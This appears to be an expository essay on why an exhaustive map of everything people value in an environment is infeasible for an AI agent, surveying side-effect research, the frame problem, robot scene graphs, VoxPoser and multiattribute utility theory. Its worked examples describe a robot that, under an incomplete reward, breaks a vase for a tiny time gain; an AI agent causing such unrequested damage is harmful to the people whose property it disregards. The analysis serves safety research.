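# Mapping everything people value in a physical environment: why an AI agent could not list it all, and what could take the list's place

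## What a complete value map would be

A value map assigns each element of an environment a number for how much people care about it. The idea belongs to AI safety, specifically the problem of how to instruct an agent, a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a household robot. People who give instructions name the job and little else, so an agent that does the job can damage things nobody thought to mention. An exhaustive value map, which would include everything that matters to people, seems to be a remedy.

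In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight route is quicker. They asked whether a designer could prevent this "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb". A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. A complete value map would include a penalty like this for everything in the room that the robot should not disturb.

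The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to improve its behaviour. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the box stands and whether the vase is upright. A feature is any aspect of the environment that can be described, whether an object, a property, a relation or an event. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent adjusts this function to collect as much reward over time as it can. The reward function determines how much reward the agent receives. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), it assigns a real number to every state, while a separate transition function gives the probability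 of each next state after the agent acts.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for, and it need not be bad. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, count every change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, welcome or not. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study only the undesired ones that the agent's model of the world omits. Some undesired side effects are worth accepting. *Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid running over ants. A value map needs numbers because a list of things to leave alone cannot show that running over a cat is worse than running over an ant.

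### The office, and the sum

The example office contains six things. A box has to reach the far wall, and a vase of water is in the way. There is also a rug, as in the main example of Saisubramanian and colleagues, where an agent dirties the rug by pushing a box across it because its model has no information about rugs. A phone lies on the floor. Amodei and colleagues used a stray phone to argue that a cleaning robot should throw out a candy wrapper but set aside something that might belong to someone. On the desk is a stack of papers that someone has sorted into a deliberate order, which a robot could ruin without creasing a sheet. The sixth thing is a door that someone left open on purpose, which looks exactly like one that someone forgot to close.

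To turn this into a value map, write the state as a list of features f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, each with a numerical value. Let one feature equal 1 if the box has arrived and 0 if it has not, another equal 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, and so on. Elapsed time can go on the list too. Each feature fᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, which expresses how much people care about it, and the value of the state is the weighted sum:

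V(s) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose the robot can go straight, which takes 4 seconds but breaks the vase and dirties the rug, or take a detour, which takes 10 seconds and harms nothing. If we score the final states with some arbitrary weights, the phone, the papers and the door score the same on both routes, so they drop out of the comparison.

| Feature | Weight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
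| Box delivered | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vase whole | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rug clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Seconds elapsed | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Total | | 9.6 | 16 |

The robot takes the detour. Deleting the rows for the vase and the rug leaves a typical proxy objective, which is the reward function a designer writes down and covers only part of what people care about. The straight route still scores 9.6, but the detour falls to 9, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase to gain 0.6.

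Leaving a feature out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Two states that differ only in that feature get the same total, so the agent is indifferent between them, and any small advantage elsewhere settles the choice. Amodei and colleagues say such an objective implicitly expresses indifference, and they warn that an agent could cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. A weight of zero can be correct, as it is for a candy wrapper nobody wants. But the agent treats the wrapper, which someone considered and gave a zero, the same way as the vase, which nobody considered, so inspecting its totals won't distinguish the two cases.

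The plain sum is also the simplest form of a value map. In it, an unbroken vase has the same value whatever has happened to the rug, the phone or the door, but how much people value one thing sometimes depends on the state of others.

### Listing, valuing and acting

To make and use such a map, someone has to list the features, someone has to give each one a value, and the agent has to choose its actions by the total. Each of these steps can go wrong independently of the others.

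Listing fails most obviously when a designer does not think of something. Klassen and colleagues describe other ways for a goal to end up incomplete, and these matter more as agents come to use models learned from data instead of models built by hand. The person who sets the goal may not know which terms the model contains. Or the model may have no term for something people value, in which case nobody can ask the agent directly to protect it, even if they foresee the damage. For example, if the model has a term for each of the papers on the desk but none for their order, nobody can assign a weight to the order.

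Assigning values raises a different problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the penalty for a side effect depend on the user's tolerance as well as on the environment, so a single correct number for a dirty rug may not exist. They note that a user might accept some dirt if the clean route took ten times as long, and that the task and the side effect may be measured in different units, such as time for pushing the box and money for cleaning the rug. Their method avoids the conversion by ranking the assigned task above side effects, with a slack parameter that limits how much task performance the agent may give up to protect the rug. A value map that adds everything into one sum would still need an exchange rate between seconds and dirty rugs, and between either of these and a missing phone.

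The map scores states, so an agent using it to choose actions must also predict which state each action will lead to. In a toy example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent leaves a house without closing the door, and the wind then knocks over a vase inside. A correct weight on the vase would not protect it if the agent's model left out the wind.

### The frame problem

Predicting the result of an action includes predicting what the action leaves unchanged, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to write down. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, when they were trying to express reasoning about actions in formal logic, and it became known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one stating that painting an object gives it a new colour and the other that moving an object gives it a new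 position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. This can be fixed by adding "frame axioms", such as one stating that moving leaves colour unchanged and another that painting leaves position unchanged. With M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N axioms, so a robot with 20 actions and six properties would need nearly 120. Researchers wanted to replace these with a single default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, so they developed logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn, and the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as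 "more-or-less solved".

Amodei and colleagues noted the frame problem's likeness to side effects in a footnote, and Krakovna and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects poses the same challenge of considering every aspect the agent should not affect. Both problems involve a long list, but the frame problem concerns what does stay the same when an agent acts, whatever anybody wants, while a value map concerns what people want to stay the same. A robot with a perfect solution to the frame problem would correctly predict that the straight route breaks the vase and leaves the papers in order. It would still take that route if its objective gave the vase no weight. The logicians' shortcut, inertia, is a good default because most actions leave most ordinary properties alone. Assuming that people want everything left as it is would be less safe, since that is wrong about the candy wrapper and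 the box itself. Penalties on change start from a refined version of this assumption and have to deal with its exceptions.

### What "infeasible" can mean

The claim that nobody could make an exhaustive value map can mean three things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

It can mean that the map is impossible in principle. The robot and its memory are part of the office. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising how such agents should reason, points out that an agent inside its environment must rely on models that fit within that environment, whereas the idealised agent of traditional theory can model the world in every detail. The list of features also has no natural end, because anyone can keep inventing new ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle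 at a time when his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a property of every particle in the universe.

Both arguments are sound against a complete description of the office, but a value map only has to cover what people care about, so it can leave out fridgeons. Someone still has to decide what to leave out. The wiki entry *low impact*, which discusses a hypothetical agent that tries to avoid large side effects of any kind, calls the question of which variables matter "value-laden". If that is right, listing and valuing are not really separate stages, because whoever makes the list needs some grasp of what people care about to know when to stop.

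The claim that a complete map is impossible can also mean, more modestly, that making one would take too much work in practice. Most of the AI safety literature makes this version of the claim. Saisubramanian and colleagues call it "practically impossible" to identify every negative side effect at design time, because agents are deployed in varied settings. *Social Impact* states that a robot has too many ways to go wrong for anyone to specify them all for each task, and Amodei and colleagues say only that listing every disruption "may not be feasible". These are plausible premises, not measurements, and they have precedents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software agents, connects the difficulty of writing complete specifications with older work on expert systems and with the economic theory of incomplete contracts. People get by with incomplete instructions because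 they share a great deal of unspoken knowledge, so a colleague asked to move a box will walk round a vase without being told. The paper argues that one cannot assume an AI agent will recover such knowledge or apply it reliably when the specification omits it, and that agents search for loopholes far faster than people do. How much work a complete map takes depends on who does it and with what tools, so this version of the claim could become false.

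It can also mean that even a complete map would be insufficient. Suppose the map is correct at nine in the morning and gives the open door a high weight because a delivery is due at ten. By eleven the delivery has been made, the room is cold, and the weight is wrong. Or suppose two people share the office and only one of them cares about the rug, so a single weight for it would not suit both. A system that listed every object in the room overnight for a few pence would remove the objection about cost, but the robot would still have the wrong weight for the door by eleven.

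## Listing what is in an environment

Robots can already do part of that overnight listing. Software can turn camera footage of a room into a labeled map, and in recent systems the labels don't have to come from a fixed set of categories.

### From camera footage to named objects

The map starts as geometry. A depth camera records a colour image and the distance to the surface at each pixel. Software can then use the camera's position to place each pixel as a point in three-dimensional space, producing a point cloud. It can also divide the room into cells and mark the ones that contain something, producing an occupancy grid. A robot can use either map to avoid a desk, but the maps don't identify the object as a desk.

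*OVIP-SG* (Hao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that adds the names. For each frame of video, a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, lists the kinds of object in view. Some entries are mistakes, so the software keeps only words that recur over several frames. A second model draws a box round each object on the list, and a third traces the object's outline inside the box, a step called segmentation. A fourth, CLIP, turns the image of the object into numbers that software can compare with the numbers for a word or phrase. Researchers call this approach open-vocabulary detection, because nobody has to fix the categories in advance. The system then uses the depth readings to place each outlined object in the room.

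The software still has to work out whether the mug in this frame is the mug from the last one. It compares position and appearance, merges detections that match, and adds a new entry for those that don't. Small objects can be lost when detections are merged. ConceptGraphs, an earlier system, could give a perfect overlap score when a small detection lay inside a larger object, so a vase in a bookcase might become part of the bookcase. Hao and colleagues instead divided the volume the two boxes share by the volume they cover together. If the vase's box takes up a hundredth of the bookcase's, the score falls from 1 to 0.01. They also subtracted points when the two labels disagreed. In one test room, the vase had no entry of its own until they made these corrections.

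Roboticists increasingly store the result as a scene graph, which *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes as a significant advance on grids and point clouds. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene graph by its nodes and edges. Each node is an entity, such as an object, a part or a room, tied to the points it occupies and carrying attributes such as colour, material or whether it is open. Edges record relations, such as that the phone is on the floor or that a switch controls a light. Nodes can also sit in layers, with objects inside rooms and rooms inside floors, and any of this can change over time. A scene graph is close to the list f₁, f₂, …, fₙ that a value map needs, except that it lacks the weights.

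### How much of a room reaches the list

Hao and colleagues tested their map on six scenes from Replica, a simulated indoor benchmark, using 52 categories of object. Counting each category equally, the map had the right label 51.3% of the time, against 45.0% for ConceptGraphs. Its accuracy rose to 64.6% when the scoring also used the label stored with each object. The system recovered 71.2% of the objects in the largest third but only 25.4% of those in the smallest, so it is more likely to miss small objects such as phones. Using a better vision-language model helped little, as accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points across the four tested, which included GPT-5.5. Hao and colleagues expected this, because that model only proposes names and CLIP supplies the features behind the final labels.

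A list can also contain things that are not there. The system searched two scanned interiors for 22 objects that were present and 22 that were absent. It reported 20 of the present objects, but also eight of the absent ones. In all eight cases the image showed something resembling the target, so some of these errors may be disagreements about labels.

Maps of this kind now cover far more than a room. Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025), in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, built one in real time that attaches a written description to each object, using recordings that lasted up to 35.8 minutes and covered up to 1.64 km. On a single desktop graphics card, the system could describe about five new fragments a second. At that rate, it would describe roughly 11,000 over the longest recording, before merging duplicates. A language model using the map answered 71.1% of yes-or-no questions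 correctly, but when asked where something was, it was off by an average of 42 metres. The system had difficulty with small objects and tended to describe objects as typical of their kind, for example by giving lift doors handles.

*FOUND-IT* (Maggio, Gorlo and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with the example office. It tested a system on an office with 33 labelled objects. The system found 70% of them, although its boxes overlapped the true ones by only 30% on average. It also found 89% of 18 objects in a cubicle and 66% of 28 in an apartment. A variant of *Clio* (2024), an earlier system from the same laboratory, had already found 70% of the office objects with an overlap of 17%, so the newer system drew more accurate boxes there but did not find a larger share of the objects. The researchers also gave the system the name of each object to find, which is easier than noticing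 objects unprompted, as an exhaustive list requires.

Most of these tests are short and take place indoors. *Open-Set 3D Scene Graphs for Field Robotics* (2026), an outdoor case study, points out that the usual metrics show little about how well a map performs under repeated use, long operation or large changes in the surroundings. Rotondi and colleagues consider operation over months or years an open problem. These look like engineering limits, though, and nothing in the results suggests that a robot could never list the visible objects in an office.

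### VoxPoser, a map with values in it

None of these maps attaches a value to anything. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that assigns values to locations in space. The system controls a robot arm at a table, and the paper's main example is an instruction to open the top drawer and watch out for the vase.

A language model, GPT-4, splits the instruction into stages, such as grasping the handle and pulling the drawer open. For each stage it writes a short Python program that gives a detector the name of an object, such as the vase, and gets back a box. Segment Anything, a segmentation model, turns the box into an outline, and a video tracker follows the outline as things move. The system then uses depth readings to convert the outline into points in space.

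The program then fills in grids of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. One grid holds attraction and another holds avoidance, and both start at zero everywhere. High attraction values go at the drawer handle and high avoidance values go around the vase. Smoothing spreads the numbers into neighbouring cells, so the pull strengthens towards the handle and the push fades with distance from the vase. The planner combines the two grids, giving attraction twice the weight of avoidance, and searches step by step for a path through good cells. The cost of a path is:

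F = −(V(p₁) + V(p₂) + … + V(pₙ))

Here pⱼ is the cell the gripper occupies at step j, and V is the combined value of that cell. The robot makes the first move on the path and then plans again. It does this five times a second, so it can respond if somebody moves the vase. Other grids set the gripper's speed and rotation and whether it is open or closed.

The arm succeeded in 88% of trials across five everyday tasks, with ten trials per task, and in 70% when the experimenters pushed the arm, moved objects or undid its progress. A version in which the language model could only choose from simple ready-made movements succeeded in 24% of trials without this interference and none with it. The real-world task most like the vase example was moving to one object while staying away from another. VoxPoser did this in nine of ten trials, and in eight of ten with interference. In simulation, pushing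 a block to a target while avoiding an obstacle worked only about half the time.

Huang and colleagues also found that, in simulation, VoxPoser made fewer mistakes in specifying values than either system they compared it with. On the real robot, most errors came from perception rather than from specifying values, because the detector was sensitive to the initial position of objects and less reliable at detecting their parts.

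Each of these maps has a million cells per grid but serves only one instruction, so it isn't the value map the office robot needs. The gripper avoids the vase because the user said to watch out for it. If the user had only asked for the drawer, the avoidance grid would have stayed at zero around the vase unless the language model added a penalty unprompted. A zero there has the same effect as leaving the vase out of the weighted sum. The language model does contribute some common sense, such as moving a fork to the other side of the bowl when a user mentioned being left-handed. But none of the reported tasks tested whether it would protect an object that nobody had mentioned.

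Newer models have since replaced the ones VoxPoser used for perception. Hao and colleagues use SAM2 and Maggio and colleagues use SAM3, both successors to Segment Anything. For control, much of robotics has turned to vision-language-action models, single networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Such a network replaces the detector, the grid and the planner, but it has no separate grid of values that a person could inspect or correct. Scene-graph systems still build explicit maps, but these record what is where without assigning values.

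### What the office inventory would miss

If one of the better systems spent a night in the example office, it would probably list the box, the rug and the door, quite possibly the vase, and perhaps the phone. The list would still leave out much of what matters about these objects.

Some things in an environment are hard to list because they are small. Kim and Kim (2026), in *OP3DSG*, built a benchmark with 251 objects and 414 parts, such as handles, knobs and buttons, and their system found 83.6% of the parts. A part counted as found if the predicted box touched the true one at all and the right label was among the top three matches. Requiring an overlap of just 10% cut the figure to 25.8%. The system also relied on a table, written by people, of the parts each kind of object tends to have, and without the table it found 45.9%. Parts are difficult partly because the underlying models learned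 mostly from whole objects. Given the phrase "a chair leg", for example, CLIP highlights the chair. Sharper cameras and more training on parts should help with these parts and with details such as a hairline crack in the vase.

Other facts are physical but out of view, such as what is in a drawer or whether a phone is recording. A scene graph can store these as attributes. *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands* (2026) describes REACT, a system that lets a robot track and update the states of objects over time. But to learn a hidden state, the robot needs a different sensor or has to go and look, and people may not want it to open their drawers.

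Arrangements are partly visible. *Relationship-Aware Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph for Task Reasoning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that identified the chairs, table and bin blocking the exits. A list of separate objects would not show that they were blocking anything. Kim and Kim's system recovered only about half of the labelled relations in their benchmark by the top-three standard, and *RelWitness* (2026) warns that models can propose relations that are plausible for a pair of objects but false in the actual scene. Better perception should reduce both kinds of error, and it might reveal that the papers on a desk are in date order. But if someone sorted them by how urgently each needs a reply, a robot could record their order perfectly and still assume it was accidental.

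The door is harder because one left open on purpose reflects the same light as one that someone forgot to close, so a better camera won't help. A record of the past might distinguish them if the robot saw someone wedge the door open and go to meet a delivery. *GESTO* (2026) points out that most scene graphs are static, so they leave out the timing of events and what people do with the objects around them. A longer memory would also help with ownership, since footage of someone putting the phone down is evidence, though not proof, of whose it is. They may have borrowed it, and ownership depends on agreements people may have made years ago and somewhere else.

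An object's sentimental value may not be detectable from anything in the room. A vase from a friend who has since died could matter far more to its owner than an identical one from the same shop, and an atom-by-atom scan would not show why. The owner could explain, but the agent would then be learning from a person rather than from sensing the vase.

Collecting more data can itself harm privacy. Some papers are marked "confidential", but whether a page is private often depends on who is reading it. A robot that reads every sheet on a desk to list what is there has already done the harm if nobody wanted the sheets read.

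An inventory of what exists also leaves out what does not exist yet, such as the ten o'clock delivery or the puddle from a vase the robot breaks. Side effects can create new things as well as damage things already on the list. Sensors cannot record something before it exists, so the map would need predictions of what could appear. Rotondi and colleagues describe systems that predict people's movements or the likely future positions of objects, but they call the future evolution of scenes comparatively understudied.

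### Choosing the level of detail

Even with everything in plain view, someone has to decide what counts as one thing. *ASHiTA* (2025) gives the example of a bag with a zipper, where it is unclear whether the zipper counts as an object or only the bag does. Maggio and colleagues had a heart made of metal washers, and their map correctly returned one object when they queried it for "heart" and 45 for "washer".

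The choice of what to list affects the total in a value map. Suppose a robot brushes against the heart and leaves the washers in a heap. A map that lists the heart shows that it is gone, but a map that lists only washers shows no loss, because all 45 are still there and undamaged. Listing both would catch the damage, but then someone has to decide how much of the heart's value is already counted in the washers, or the total will include some of it twice.

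Robotics researchers have mostly let the task determine how detailed a map should be. *Clio* starts from a list of tasks in plain language and builds the smallest map sufficient to complete them. Maggio and colleagues removed the need to fix that list in advance. Their system stores selected video frames with a numerical summary of each. It forms objects only when a query arrives, by finding and segmenting the matching frames, which takes about a tenth of a second. A robot can therefore treat a stove as one object while crossing the kitchen and pick out the knobs when it has to turn the stove off. Matching objects to tasks remains error-prone. On a benchmark of multi-step household tasks, the system located the right object for 39.7% of steps and got every step right in 19.0% of tasks, although the test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model.

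Fitting the map to the task makes sense for completing the task, but it makes side effects harder to avoid. To carry a box across the office, a robot needs a map of only the box, the clear floor and the far wall. The map can leave out the order of the papers and whether the rug is clean. Side effects are changes the task did not call for, so a map limited to what the task requires will tend to omit the features they involve.

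Keeping the video frames is safer because the information remains available for a later query, but something has to prompt that query. A robot could search its frames for fragile objects or for arrangements that look deliberate, though how well current models would choose such searches needs to be tested. Choosing them requires some of the knowledge of what people care about that the value map was meant to provide.

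Adding more levels to the map does not settle what counts as a single entry. Rotondi and colleagues note that designers often hard-code the layers of a scene graph, and that outdoors, where no walls separate regions, the divisions rest on subjective or functional criteria. The same problem occurs indoors on a smaller scale. Maggio and colleagues describe a living room with a corner for children's toys, which is one room or two depending on the task. Cataloguing the objects in an office is becoming practical, so the difficulty of doing it is a weakening objection to a value map. But even a perfect scan would not determine whether to list the desk, the stack of papers, each sheet or the order of the sheets, because that depends on which of them someone would mind losing.

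## How many values the map would need

Suppose someone has decided what to list in the office, and the list has 300 objects with five yes-or-no attributes each, such as whether an object is whole, clean, dry, upright and in its usual place. That makes 1,500 features. The number of values the map needs depends on whether people care about these features separately or in combination.

### The count

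If the values simply add together, the map is a weighted sum and needs 1,500 weights. At ten seconds per judgement, one person could supply them in a little over four hours.

If the value of one feature can depend on another, the sum needs an extra weight wᵢⱼ for each pair, which counts only when both features equal 1:

V(s) = (sum of all wᵢfᵢ) + (sum of all wᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Giving each pair of the 1,500 features its own weight adds 1,124,250 weights (1,500 × 1,499 ÷ 2). Groups of three or more features can also have their own weights. If any combination can matter, the map needs one number for each of the 2^1500 possible states.

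| What can affect the value | Numbers to supply | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1,500 | about 4 hours |
| Pairs as well | 1,124,250 more | about 130 days without rest |
| Groups of three as well | 561,375,500 more | about 178 years |
| Any combination | 2¹⁵⁰⁰ in all, about 10⁴⁵¹ | cannot be done |

The pairs could be covered by paying a thousand people for about three hours' work. Hiring more people would not make the last row feasible. If every atom in the observable universe had answered one question a second since the Big Bang, there would be fewer than 10⁹⁸ answers. Crossing out impossible states, such as a shattered vase that is full of water, wouldn't help much. If only one state in a billion billion were possible, about 10⁴³³ would remain. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) also gives the number of outcomes as the reason it is usually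 infeasible to assess preferences outcome by outcome.

### Why values in an office interact

Suppose a drawer holds two spare keys. Together they are worth 10 to the owner, but either one alone is worth 9, because one is enough to get in. Adding up a separate weight for each key cannot reproduce these values. Weights of 9 make the two keys worth 18 together, and weights of 5 make a single key worth only 5. Adding a pair weight of −8, which counts only when both keys are present, gives the correct total, since 9 + 9 − 8 = 10.

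The stack of papers is harder because it involves so many features. Twenty sheets can lie in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A designer might use features such as "sheet 7 is in seventh place" and give each a weight. If the robot moved the top sheet to the bottom, every sheet would be out of place and the score would fall to zero, although 19 sheets would still be in sequence. A better set of features records which sheet is higher in each pair. There are 190 pairs, and the same move changes only 19 of them.

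So whether values add up depends partly on how someone describes the room. The value of the keys is a sum if the features are "at least one key is here", with a weight of 9, and "both keys are here", with a weight of 1. But somebody has to think of those features, so some of the work moves from assigning values back to listing features.

Water near electronics can reverse a preference. The phone is usually better off on the desk than on the floor, where someone might step on it. But if the vase of water is on the desk, the phone may be safer on the floor. A single weight for "phone on the desk" would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other.

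### When a plain sum is enough

Decision theorists have worked out when a person's preferences fit a plain sum. The basic condition is preferential independence, a central idea in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Split the features into a group X and the rest, Y. In the definition that Boutilier and colleagues use, X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all settings x₁ and x₂ of X and all settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

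x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". In other words, a person's ranking of the settings of X stays the same whatever the other features are, as long as they are held fixed. The position of the phone fails this test because its ranking depends on the vase.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that this condition can guarantee that an additive value function exists, meaning a sum of one score per feature that ranks every state as the person would. The result holds when at least three features matter, every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest, and some technical conditions are met.

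The requirement covers groups of features as well as single ones. Each key meets it alone, since having that key is better than not having it, whether or not the other is lost. But key A and the robot's time fail it as a group. While key B is safe, the owner may not want the robot to spend a minute rescuing key A. Once key B is lost, the rescue is worth a minute. The ranking of "key A saved, minute spent" against "key A lost, minute saved" therefore depends on key B, and no plain sum can represent that.

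One technical condition, solvability, is a poor fit for an office. It means roughly that some adjustment to one feature can exactly offset a change in another. Gonzales, a researcher in Paris, points out that requiring this of every feature rules out applications with discrete variables. Whether a vase is whole or broken is one such variable. Time and money vary more smoothly, and *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that some features can be exempt. But at least three must be solvable if independence is the only other assumption. A map with only yes-or-no features could therefore pass every independence test and still not be guaranteed an additive form.

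A sum can also rank states correctly but misstate how much better one is than another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticizes some published applications that justify an additive function by citing preferential independence but never mention the accompanying assumptions about strength of preference.

Strength of preference matters when the robot is unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose one route has an even chance of saving both keys or losing both, while another is certain to lose exactly one key, equally likely to be either. Each key has a 50% chance of surviving on either route, so any plain sum gives the routes the same score. With the owner's actual values, the first route is worth 5 on average and the second is worth 9. Under uncertainty, a plain sum is correct only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each individual feature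 the same chances.

### Adding up small groups

Most preferences probably fall somewhere between a plain sum and a table in which everything interacts. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use a model for this middle ground. A generalised additive model adds up scores for small groups of features, and the groups may overlap:

u(s) = u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + … + uₘ(sₘ)

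Here sⱼ is the part of the state that belongs to group j. Take seven features of the office: two keys in the drawer, the vase, the phone and the papers on or off the desk, the rug clean or dirty, and the box delivered or not. A full table would have 2⁷ = 128 entries. Suppose the keys interact with each other, and the vase interacts with both the phone and the papers, but nothing else interacts. Three small tables then cover the first five features:

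| Group | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A, key B in the drawer | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Vase, phone on the desk | 0 | 1 | 2 | −20 |
| Vase, papers on the desk | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The rug adds 2 if it is clean, and the box adds 10 if it has arrived. Including the zeros for a dirty rug and an undelivered box, the model has 16 entries instead of 128. The model handles the phone correctly, because moving the phone to the desk adds 2 when the vase is elsewhere and subtracts 21 when the vase is there.

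Overlapping groups make it harder to ask people for the entries. The vase belongs to two groups, so someone could move the point for "vase only" from the second row to the corresponding entry in the third, and move a point between the two "both" entries in the same way, without changing any total. An individual entry therefore has no meaning by itself, and a person can't say what it should be. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore fix the neighbouring features at agreed reference values before asking about a group. They then ask about two complete outcomes for each group to put all the groups on one scale.

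They tested this on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Using 13 groups of at most five attributes each, they needed only 378 parameters to describe a customer's preferences, and the program didn't have to learn all of them. It tracked the most a customer could lose by taking the recommended car instead of the best one, given their answers so far, and chose questions likely to reduce that figure. Most of its questioning strategies cut the figure from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The groups kept the questioning short, but the customers were simulated, with randomly generated preferences that fitted the groups, and the researchers gave the program the groups in advance. The experiment therefore didn't test whether real customers' preferences have this structure.

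The 1,500-feature office looks manageable by the same arithmetic. If each object's five attributes can interact with one another in any way, but not with those of other objects, the map needs 300 tables of 32 entries. These 9,600 numbers would take about 27 hours to judge. Allowing 3,000 pairs of features from different objects to interact would add about eight hours. It is hard to know which 3,000 to include, because checking every possible pair would again take 130 days.

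### Preferences that depend on conditions

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, uses rankings instead of numbers. For each feature, a person says which other features affect their preference about it, then ranks its possible values for each combination of those features, all else being equal. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

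The owner might prefer the office door open when a delivery is due and closed otherwise, and the heater on when the door is closed and off when it is open. That takes four short statements, two for the door and two for the heater. If each of the 1,500 features depended on at most three others, the owner would give at most eight rankings per feature, or 12,000 altogether. At ten seconds each, that would take about 33 hours.

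Finding the best state is also quick, provided the dependencies don't form a loop. The program starts with the features that don't depend on any others and works down the network, setting each feature to its preferred value given those already set. The time this takes is proportional to the number of features.

The robot, however, often has to choose between imperfect states. The owner wants the vase whole and the rug clean, and neither preference depends on the other. If the robot can protect only one of them, the CP-net doesn't determine which it should be. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that statements of this kind don't settle specific trade-offs. Even when a CP-net does imply that one state is better than another, working this out can be slow. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-hard even when the CP-net has no loops,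 so no known method is fast in every case. CP-nets therefore make it easy to record how the owner would like the office to be, but they are poorly suited to weighing a clean rug against an intact vase.

### Whether clever questions could avoid the count

An owner and a robot could skip most of the table by having a conversation in which each answer determines the next question. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, investigated how much communication this can avoid in auctions where people bid for combinations of items, such as radio spectrum licences. The auctioneer wants to divide L items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible, but only the bidders know what each bundle is worth to them. Each item is either in a bundle or not, so a bidder's valuation has the same form as a value table over yes-or-no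 features. With 30 items, it has more than a billion entries.

Nisan and Segal proved that if valuations can take any form, every procedure that finds the best division requires communicating at least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder would need to describe their whole valuation. This holds even if all the bidders are honest.

The proof uses two bidders. If the first values a bundle S at v(S), the second values the remaining items at v(all) − v(S), so every division has the same total value, v(all). But if the first bidder valued any one bundle slightly more, giving them that bundle would become the best division. A procedure therefore can't overlook any bundle, because the first bidder might value that one slightly more.

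Accepting a less valuable division doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees at least half the maximum value. To guarantee more than half for 40 items, the bidders would have to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal calculated would take 164 years to type.

The office has a similar pair, an owner who knows what each state is worth and a robot that knows how much effort each would take to reach. If the values and the effort could both follow any pattern, talking to each other would not let them avoid the exponential count. But this worst-case result shows only that some valuations have no short procedure, not that people have such valuations.

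Nisan and Segal's other results show that the amount of communication needed depends heavily on the pattern of values. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, L prices are enough. If each item adds less as the bundle grows, as a second spare key does, finding the exact best division still takes exponential communication. But giving each item in turn to the bidder who gains most from it guarantees half of the maximum value, and requires only one number per bidder per item. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which even the average case is exponential, but they did not claim these were realistic. They compared their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, which has led researchers to study narrower cases but hasn't made real voting systems useless.

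Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In his model, a person and an AI system exchange messages until their estimates of how well an objective is being met are probably close. He proved that, for one objective and two parties, the number of messages needed is at most proportional to the number of possible states, D, plus a term that depends on the precision they want. In the office, D would be 2¹⁵⁰⁰, though particular pairs might need far fewer messages. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson that removes D if the two parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is. Nayebi's own lower bound grows with the number of objectives, and if every state needed its own objective, the objectives would amount to the unstructured table again.

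### What the count rules out

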